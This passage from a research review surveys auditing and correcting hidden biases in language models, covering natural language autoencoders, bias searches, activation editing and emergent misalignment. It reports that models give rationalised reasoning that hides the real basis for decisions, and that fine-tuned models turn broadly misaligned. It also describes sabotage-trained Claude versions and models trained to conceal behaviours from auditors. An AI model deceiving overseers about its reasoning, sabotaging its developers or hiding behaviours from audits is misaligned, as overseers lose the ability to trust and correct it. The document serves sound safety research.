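- **Hidden codes.** They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the verbaliser doesn't seem to hide much information in its exact wording.
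- **False claims.** Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more reliable. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average.
- **Effects on behaviour.** In a toy task, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did when they steered with a random vector.

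The editing experiment is the best evidence that an explanation can capture something the model uses, because the edit never mentioned odd numbers. The checks on false claims cover only statements about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model considers this applicant unreliable", which can't be checked against the text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. For example, if career gaps and unreliability usually occur together in the training text, the verbaliser could write "employment gap" and the reconstructor could fill in the direction for unreliability. The reconstruction score would be high, but a reader would learn nothing about the negative evaluation.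 An experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, fits this concern. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make an NLA more useful either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tracked their scores on tasks that resemble auditing. All the scores rose in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and the technique behind a mathematical answer. In another task, a judge had to tell from an explanation whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong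 answer. Neither longer training nor any change to the method clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, better explanations wouldn't replace experiments that change the input.

Qwen guessed the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself, under almost every wording of the question. An NLA can therefore reveal information that a model holds but doesn't use when asked for it. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones also made the checkable claims substantially more accurate.

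### Searching through decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, look for hidden tendencies without using activations. Their automated search needs only a set of inputs, such as loan applications, and the model's decisions and written reasoning. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair, and call a bias *unverbalised* if it rarely appears among the model's stated reasons.

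The audit finds candidate features by sorting the applications into ten groups by similarity, taking three from each, and asking a language model which features might affect a decision. The language model isn't shown the target model's decisions. For each feature, another prompt produces two versions of an application, one that makes the feature prominent and one that removes it. A judge model then discards features whose two versions also differ in other ways, which eliminates 42 percent of the candidates.

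The target model decides on both versions. Pairs with the same decision say nothing about the direction of a bias, so the statistical test, McNemar's, uses only the pairs where the decision differs. If b pairs favour the version with the feature and c favour the version without it, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Random variation alone should split the differing pairs about evenly. Suppose 2,500 pairs include 220 that differ in one direction and 130 in the other. The test statistic is 90²/350, or about 23, and a value that large would arise by chance only about once or twice in a million tests. The effect on approvals is only 90 in 2,500, or 3.6 percentage points. To limit false alarms, the researchers divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of features tested, so with 50 features each must pass at 0.1 percent. They also test in stages, stopping early for features with very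 strong evidence or little chance of reaching significance, which saves about a third of the computation.

The search covered seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In hiring, five of the models favoured women by about 3 to 5 points without citing gender. Every unverbalised gender effect in the three tasks favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the group associated with a minority. The search also found tendencies that earlier manual studies hadn't covered. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job didn't require it. Two Gemma models approved loans more often when the application had a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

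Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one version of the applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. The models that Lu and colleagues steered also wrote arguments to fit a verdict, but nobody had imposed a verdict on Claude Sonnet 4.

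Arcuschin and colleagues use strict tests that suppress borderline findings, so the number of biases they detect is a lower bound. They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds for the same reason, but the sizes could be too high, because weak effects pass a strict test mainly when chance exaggerates them. For about a third of the detected biases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the size includes zero.

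The search can also miss a bias that a model denies. A feature counts as verbalised even when the reasoning mentions it only to call it irrelevant, as it might with an applicant's background, and the search drops any feature verbalised in more than 30 percent of the relevant responses. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such disclaimers, so its short list of unverbalised biases doesn't mean that it has few biases. The other main limit is that the candidate biases come from a language model, which will readily suggest gender, accent or a career gap but may not suggest a prior that would surprise everyone.

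To test the search against known answers, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The search caught 85 percent of the secret biases and correctly set aside all the open ones. An instruction in the prompt is an even more artificial substitute for a learned prior than the training in an auditing game.

### From planted to natural priors

Planted tendencies are probably easier to find than natural ones in some ways. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas natural tendencies may be more diffuse. In their results, models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples. Natural priors seem closer to the second kind, since nobody writes documents about them for the model to read. On the models trained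 on example conversations and given the stronger concealment training, success averaged 22.2 percent across tools, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. This figure may be too pessimistic for natural priors, though, because most don't come with training to conceal them.

Some methods also require a copy of the model from before it acquired the prior. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted a model's original activations from those of versions trained to keep a secret word. Translating the difference into text revealed the word for most of these versions. The same comparison could help find a prior that arose in post-training, if the developer kept the model from before that training. The comparison isn't available for a prior from pretraining, because there is no earlier working model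 without it.

A real model also has many tendencies at once, and evidence of one can get lost among the others. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed the results identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but all five models also misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, which obscured the clear cases in the averages. These saboteurs sometimes stated their goal outright, whereas a 3-point bias in hiring shows up only when many conversations are compared.

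Without an answer key, auditors can still confirm a natural prior once they have a candidate. Arcuschin and colleagues did so by changing one feature and counting decisions, and Anthropic did so by finding the faulty translations. Auditors can't directly measure how many priors they missed, but they can estimate the total the way biologists estimate animal populations, from the overlap between two samples. If one audit confirms 20 priors and a second, independent audit confirms 15, of which 10 are on both lists, the first audit found two-thirds of what the second did. That suggests its 20 priors are about two-thirds of the total, which would be about 30, of which the two audits together found 25. But two audits that rely on similar language models for ideas will tend to find and miss the same priors, which makes the estimate too low.

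## Can a prior be removed or held in bounds without retraining?

Once an audit has confirmed a prior, the easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the feature that triggers it. If that fails, developers can hide the feature from the model or change the activations that represent it. These methods require no further training and are easy to undo.

### Telling a model to ignore something

In the shopping experiments described earlier, telling agents to ignore a product's position barely reduced its effect. Instructions about race and gender aren't reliable either. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested them on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. The paper varied the person's race and gender, and included a blinded version of each scenario that mentioned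 neither. The table shows how far, in log-odds of "yes", the models' answers were on average from their answers to the blinded version.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A difference of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about 3.8, and a difference of 5.46 by about 235. The three instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people under each of them. But individual decisions moved further from the blinded ones, partly because the instructions often made "yes" more likely for everyone. A developer who compared only group averages would see an improvement and miss this shift.

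Christian and Mazor got better results by showing each model the answer of a second copy that had read only the blinded version and so had nothing to ignore. Both models overwhelmingly adopted the copy's answer, and no significant differences between groups remained. But developers would have to build this step in, because when the models were told to ignore race and gender and could call a copy themselves, Qwen called one only 30 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 only 24 percent.

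*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) also found that hiding the feature worked better than an instruction to ignore it. Five models scored Japanese résumés that were identical except for the names from 1 to 10, and those with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. Instructing the models to completely disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o then refused 42 percent of requests because the redaction triggered its content filter.

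An instruction can strengthen the tendency it is meant to suppress. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) measured how often a patient's gender changed the urgency models assigned in emergency triage. A fairness instruction raised this rate from 12.7 to 34.3 percent in Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 9.9 to 38.1 percent in GPT-4.1-Nano, although it made Gemini-3-Flash treat men and women more equally. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several published debiasing prompts and found none that worked consistently across models.

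A model told to ignore a feature still has the information. To follow the instruction, it has to work out how the feature affected its judgement and compensate by the right amount, but models have limited knowledge of what sways them. Mentioning the feature may also make it more salient. That could explain the triage results, but nobody has tested it there.

### Hiring decisions in a realistic setting

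An instruction that works in a simple test can fail once the prompt resembles real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the names and pronouns, to signal whether the candidate was Black or white and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a long statement on fair hiring.

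In the simple version of the task, the four open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates, averaged over the instructions, differed by at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added the name of a real company, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

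Meta's description included phrases about diversity, which might have explained the direction of the gaps, but deleting them made little difference. Part of the increase in the gaps may come from tougher standards. Mistral accepted 87 percent of candidates in the simple version and 40 percent with the Meta details. A fixed shift in the log-odds changes an acceptance rate of 40 percent about twice as much as one of 87 percent. Mistral's gap grew almost sixfold, though, so the added details probably also made the shift larger.

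Asking for a short chain of thought before the decision largely closed the gaps, but they reopened when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o review of the reasoning found no mention of race or gender in any of the biased conditions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the demographic signal, which its reasoning never mentioned. Given the same résumé under two names, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing in part her transferable skills from government IT work, and rejected "Todd Baker", citing in part that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

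Newer models may have weaker priors of this kind. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each, without any instruction against bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 points more often than those with Black-sounding names. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender. However, the prompts gave only basic facts about each job, much like the simple version in Karvonen and Marks's study, so the gaps could be larger in realistic use.

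### Setting a direction to a neutral value

Because instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models. At each layer, they averaged the activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference. They divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. The neutral value b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, and the edit moves every activation to that value:

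h′ = h − (u·h − b)·u

If h is (3, 4), the direction u is (1, 0) and the neutral value is 1, then u·h is 3, so the edit subtracts 2 from the first number and gives (1, 4). An activation of (−1, 4) also becomes (1, 4), so later layers receive the same vector in both cases. Steering would instead shift both activations by the same amount, for instance to (1, 4) and (−3, 4), which preserves the difference between them.

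A simpler method sets the component to zero, but this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is closer to the values the network normally produces. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every token in every layer, which stops later layers from restoring the difference along the same directions. If one direction worked for every layer, engineers could instead build the edit into the weights by removing that direction from everything the layers write to the residual stream.

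The table shows the results with the Meta details, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black or female candidates. MMLU, the multiple-choice test, is the measure of general ability.

| Model | Race gap, before and after | Gender gap, before and after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | −3.7 |
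| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | −0.5 |

The directions came from artificial texts about hiring and other kinds of decision, yet they worked on real résumés. They also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, whose students are mostly Black. In Mistral, this clue alone produced a gap of 7.6 points, which deleting names would not have removed. After the edit, the gap was 1.0 point in the other direction.

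The averages make the edit look more precise than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. The average size of its gender gap, regardless of direction, shrank only from 2.6 to 2.3 points. Some of this may be noise, since each rate comes from about 220 decisions. By the same measure, the racial gap still shrank substantially, from 10.3 to 1.6 points.

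The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. Gemma-3 12B's interview rate rose from about 48 percent for white candidates and 59 percent for Black candidates to 67 percent for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But removing only the influence of race should have produced a rate between the original two, so the edit probably also affected something else, such as how strict the model was. In the simple version of the task, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

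### What linear erasure guarantees

Smaller gaps don't show that the information is gone from the activations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced an edit that makes the covariance between the activations and the concept zero. For two groups, this means that their average activations become identical. A linear probe trained on the edited activations then provably can't achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores them.

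To do this for two groups, LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the one direction in which the group averages still differ, and undoes the rescaling. Of all the edits that remove this difference with a linear map and a constant shift, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. Karvonen and Marks's edit has no such guarantee, and because it divides by the standard deviations, its direction tilts slightly away from the difference between the averages, so part of that difference can remain.

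The proof covers only linear probes. Suppose that after the edit, one number in the activations is −1 for half the women, +1 for the other half, and 0 for all men. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression can't use it to predict gender. Squaring the number gives 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. The MLPs in a transformer are nonlinear and can compute something similar, so the model could still act on gender after a perfect linear erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts LEACE with methods that aim to make the activations fully independent of the concept, which would rule this out.

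Equal averages can also hide differences within categories. If women score 1 higher than men among nurses and 1 lower among doctors, and all four groups are the same size, the overall averages are equal, but anyone who looks only at nurses can still use the score to tell women from men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore also considers a constraint that applies within each task category.

### Switching off features in a classifier

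Both edits require examples labelled for the concept, such as texts about men and texts about women. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) replaced these labels with human judgement. The researchers trained a classifier to predict people's professions from their biographies, using data in which gender was as good a clue as the biography's real content. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that affected the classifier's predictions, inspected each one by hand, and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

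On balanced data, where gender no longer indicated the profession, the edited classifier hardly relied on it. It performed about as well as a version for which the researchers used labelled balanced data to find the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender. A person who can recognise irrelevant features may therefore not need data that separates them from the relevant ones.

Later work partly automated the inspection. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge which features were interpretable. The method also improved a biased classifier built on the larger Gemma-2-2B. Scores with and without the language model's judgments correlated at 0.81. Results also depend on which features the autoencoder finds. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), an autoencoder trained to capture rare concepts did better on the biographies than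 a general one.

Switching off one feature is rarely enough to remove a prior. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an image classifier one at a time. None of the classifier's predictions changed, because the evidence for each was spread over many features.

### Capping instead of removing

Removal suits features that should never matter. Other properties are harmless within limits, so developers only need to prevent extremes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed *activation capping* for this purpose in *The Assistant Axis* and applied it to a model's persona.

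The Assistant Axis is a direction v in a model's activations. It was computed for three open models by having them play 275 characters, averaging the activations for each character, and subtracting the average over all characters from the average for the default assistant. A model's position along the axis can drop during a conversation, especially if the user is distressed or presses the model about its own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its usual persona and eventually encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

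Capping sets a minimum τ for the position along the axis:

h′ = h − min(v·h − τ, 0)·v

If v = (1, 0) and the minimum τ is 1, the rule leaves the activation (3, 4) unchanged because its position, 3, is above the minimum. The activation (−2, 4) has a position of −2, so the rule changes it to (1, 4). The neutral-value edit would have changed both activations to (1, 4), removing the variation within the normal range as well.

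Lu, Gallagher and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions measured while the models answered questions as themselves or in character. This was close to the default assistant's average, so the cap probably also adjusts many ordinary responses slightly. They capped every token in 8 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved scores slightly. The researchers chose the threshold and layers based on results from these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new prompts. They also replayed several long conversations, including the one with Llama, and the capped models responded much more safely.

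A cap on persona can't correct a prior that belongs to the default assistant. The axis also doesn't measure harmfulness directly. *Angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the assistant, but playing a demon leads to more harmful answers. *Social Priors* (2026) measured trust by how much money models would transfer to others. A difference in trust that training had instilled was 1.766 without capping and 2.263 with it. Capping also changed the transfers themselves, so the increase may not mean that the prior became stronger, but the prior didn't disappear.

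A normal range in one setting may be wrong in another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the axis in Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish. In all 30 other languages, the assistant's average position was below the threshold set for English, so the English cap would alter its ordinary behaviour. The shift would be largest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how this would affect the answers.

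Text may be enough to keep a persona stable. *ContextEcho* (2026) found varying amounts of drift in 23 frontier models during long coding sessions, and a single piece of anchoring text largely restored the assistant's usual manner. Unlike capping, this works on models whose activations users can't access. It is also more promising than telling a model to ignore something, because the model only has to produce familiar behaviour rather than undo an influence on its judgement.

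### Side effects and substitutes

An edit to one concept can change others, because their directions can overlap. In the earlier example, the edit turned (3, 4) into (1, 4). If a relevant concept such as experience has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the edit also lowers its strength from 5 to 3.8. This overlap may explain why Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that the circuits behind harmful personas partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions. Similarly, steering with the preference vector in Gemma also overrode refusals. A general test like MMLU may miss damage to a narrow skill, so developers also need to test the decisions they care about.

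Erasure can also remove relevant information that correlates with the concept. If the women in the data used to fit an edit have less experience on average than the men, equalising the two groups' activations also removes some information about experience. A variant of LEACE called SPLINCE reduces this problem by preserving the covariance between the activations and the label that the model should predict. But if the label records past hiring decisions that favoured men, as in the data behind Amazon's tool, preserving that covariance could preserve the bias.

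Even when an edited model passes its tests, it may have switched to a substitute feature, such as the women's colleges in Amazon's tool. An edited network might use a hobby, a writing style, or a second internal representation of the same attribute. A second representation may be why deleting Gemma's preference vector barely changed its choices. The balanced biographies could show that a classifier no longer relied on gender, but not whether it had begun to rely on another irrelevant feature that also predicted profession in that data.

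Developers can look for substitutes by varying them one at a time, as Karvonen and Marks did with colleges. They can also train new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the edited activations, and compare the edited model's individual decisions with those of a blinded copy. These checks still depend on someone suspecting the right substitute, so an edited model needs auditing as much as a new model does.

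## Does retraining change a prior for good?

Unlike an instruction or a cap on activations, retraining changes a model's parameters, but its effect may not be permanent. Some parameters form a representation, and others determine how the model uses it. Retraining can change the use and leave the representation in place, so later training can make the model use it again.

### Reweighting the last layer

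The clearest example comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which trained image classifiers on birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In one training set, the background matched the bird's usual habitat in 95 percent of images. The classifier trained on it had a worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, of 73.8 percent. On plain grey backgrounds, this rose to 93.7 percent. A second classifier, trained only on images with matching backgrounds, scored 38.4 percent in its worst group but 94 percent on grey. Both classifiers had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on their answers.

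A classifier's last layer computes a score from the features z that the earlier layers produce:

s = w·z + b

Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features fixed and retrained only w and b, on a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Suppose that for a waterbird on land, the bird adds 2 to the waterbird score and the background subtracts 3, so the classifier gets it wrong. If retraining makes the bird add 3 and the background subtract only 0.5, the score becomes +2.5.

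Retraining the last layer works only if the network has already learned the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also used the joined pictures on which Shah and colleagues' networks had relied only on the simple digit. When the digit was perfectly predictive, their networks also got every image in the worst group wrong. Yet a logistic regression on the activations could recover the ignored half of the picture well if that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. If it showed a car or truck, the regression worked well only when the digit was misleading in at least a few training images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, the method could improve results for the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

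Training can also change how a language model uses a representation while leaving the representation largely intact. Berg and Kaiser found that OLMo's valence direction hardly changed during post-training, while its effect on choice grew. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to between 21 and 24 percent. The fine-tuned model could evidently still use the old honesty direction, though the incomplete recovery suggests that training had changed other things too.

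### Narrow training with broad effects

The financial advice experiment is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 chosen in advance. When the users in these requests asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

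Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered with each one.

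The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers call "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Its activity rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, but the behavioural test showed no misalignment until the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

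Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Amplifying a malicious character makes the bad training answers more probable, but also brings out the character's other habits. On this account, the persona is a kind of shortcut that lets the model fit the data without learning a rule specific to code or cars.

Researchers still dispute the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes two rival accounts, one based on the intent implied by the data and the other on the training process itself. Soligo and colleagues, for example, argue that becoming generally misaligned requires a smaller change to the parameters than misbehaving in only one domain, and is more stable. That could be true whether or not a model becomes generally misaligned by adopting a persona.

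Recent evidence suggests that the relevant structure exists before harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subject areas. These sets overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Adding the shared directions to the original model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

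The study covers one model, and it doesn't fully reproduce the original finding. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and training on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. The model had also already been through post-training, so the directions may not come from pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides other evidence that the starting model matters. Activations recorded on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be after it.

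Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can also have learned very different kinds of bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Retraining could therefore improve a model's overall rate while worsening the one behaviour that matters for its job.

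### Supplying a trait during training

If a direction carries an unwanted trait, developers may be able to stop training from strengthening it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for this purpose in 2025. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then its opposite. They keep only the responses where a judge model confirms that the prompt worked. The persona vector e, like many of the steering vectors described earlier, is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses.

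The vector can also help predict which training data will shift the trait. For each training prompt, developers compare how far the supplied response and the model's own response lie along e. If the supplied responses lie much further along it, training on them will probably strengthen the trait. This comparison can flag data with no openly malicious text, but only for traits someone has thought to measure.

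In *preventative steering*, developers add the vector αe to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. Suppose fitting the data requires a trait strength of 5 and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training changes the weights to add the missing 4. If steering adds 4 instead, the weights don't need to change the trait, and it returns to 1 when developers remove the vector. If steering adds 6, the weights have to lower the trait by 2 to fit the data.

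Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B with insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The method reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6 percent on average. It also interfered with what the data taught directly, reducing misaligned answers to legal questions from 22.7 to 3.9 percent. This is useful when the data teaches bad legal advice, but the method could also block lessons that developers want. In a reinforcement learning experiment on mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66 to 91 percent with ordinary training, but fell to 38 percent with strong preventative steering.

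Carefully chosen extra data avoided most of this interference. Kaczér and colleagues selected benign examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and filtered out refusals. Adding 5 percent of such data reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3 percent and barely affected how well the model learned the narrow task. The model gave incoherent answers more often than with preventative steering, but less often than with no defence.

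*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), removes the unwanted directions instead of adding them. It sets the activations' components along those directions to zero while the model learns, so training can't lower the loss by making later layers use them. Nadaf applied the same kind of projection throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so part of the drop may be because it learned less.

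To separate these effects, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used training data with one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice about extreme sports. Across nine such setups, preventative steering gave a better trade-off on average than concept ablation, and the paper's own method did better than both. This method first trains a removable set of extra parameters on the unwanted trait, then keeps them switched on while the model learns the task. The confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking varies a lot between setups.

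Preventative steering can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination. On Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest preventative steering left hallucination at 77.3 percent but reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3 to 4.4 percent. With sycophancy data, steering slightly raised the success rate on the same benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B, from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Varying the steering strength changed MMLU accuracy by at most 2.1 points in any of the three models, so a check of general ability would have missed both changes. Each result comes from a single run.

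### Automating the search for a correction

Developers can also treat retraining as a search problem, trying many methods and keeping whichever scores best. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this search to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures in small open models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods and trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, without copying answers from a stronger model.

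The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The total was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40 percent but the geometric mean is zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

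The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on larger models and reduced the failures in almost all the multi-turn audits run with Petri. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation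 of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65 percent on an alignment score based on Petri, close to the released model's 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri here, so the score is weaker evidence of generalisation than the Petri results on the smaller models.

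The agents need a measure of the failure before they can start, so they cannot correct a prior that nobody has found. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research that is hard to supervise could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a correction that had failed.

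### How long a correction lasts

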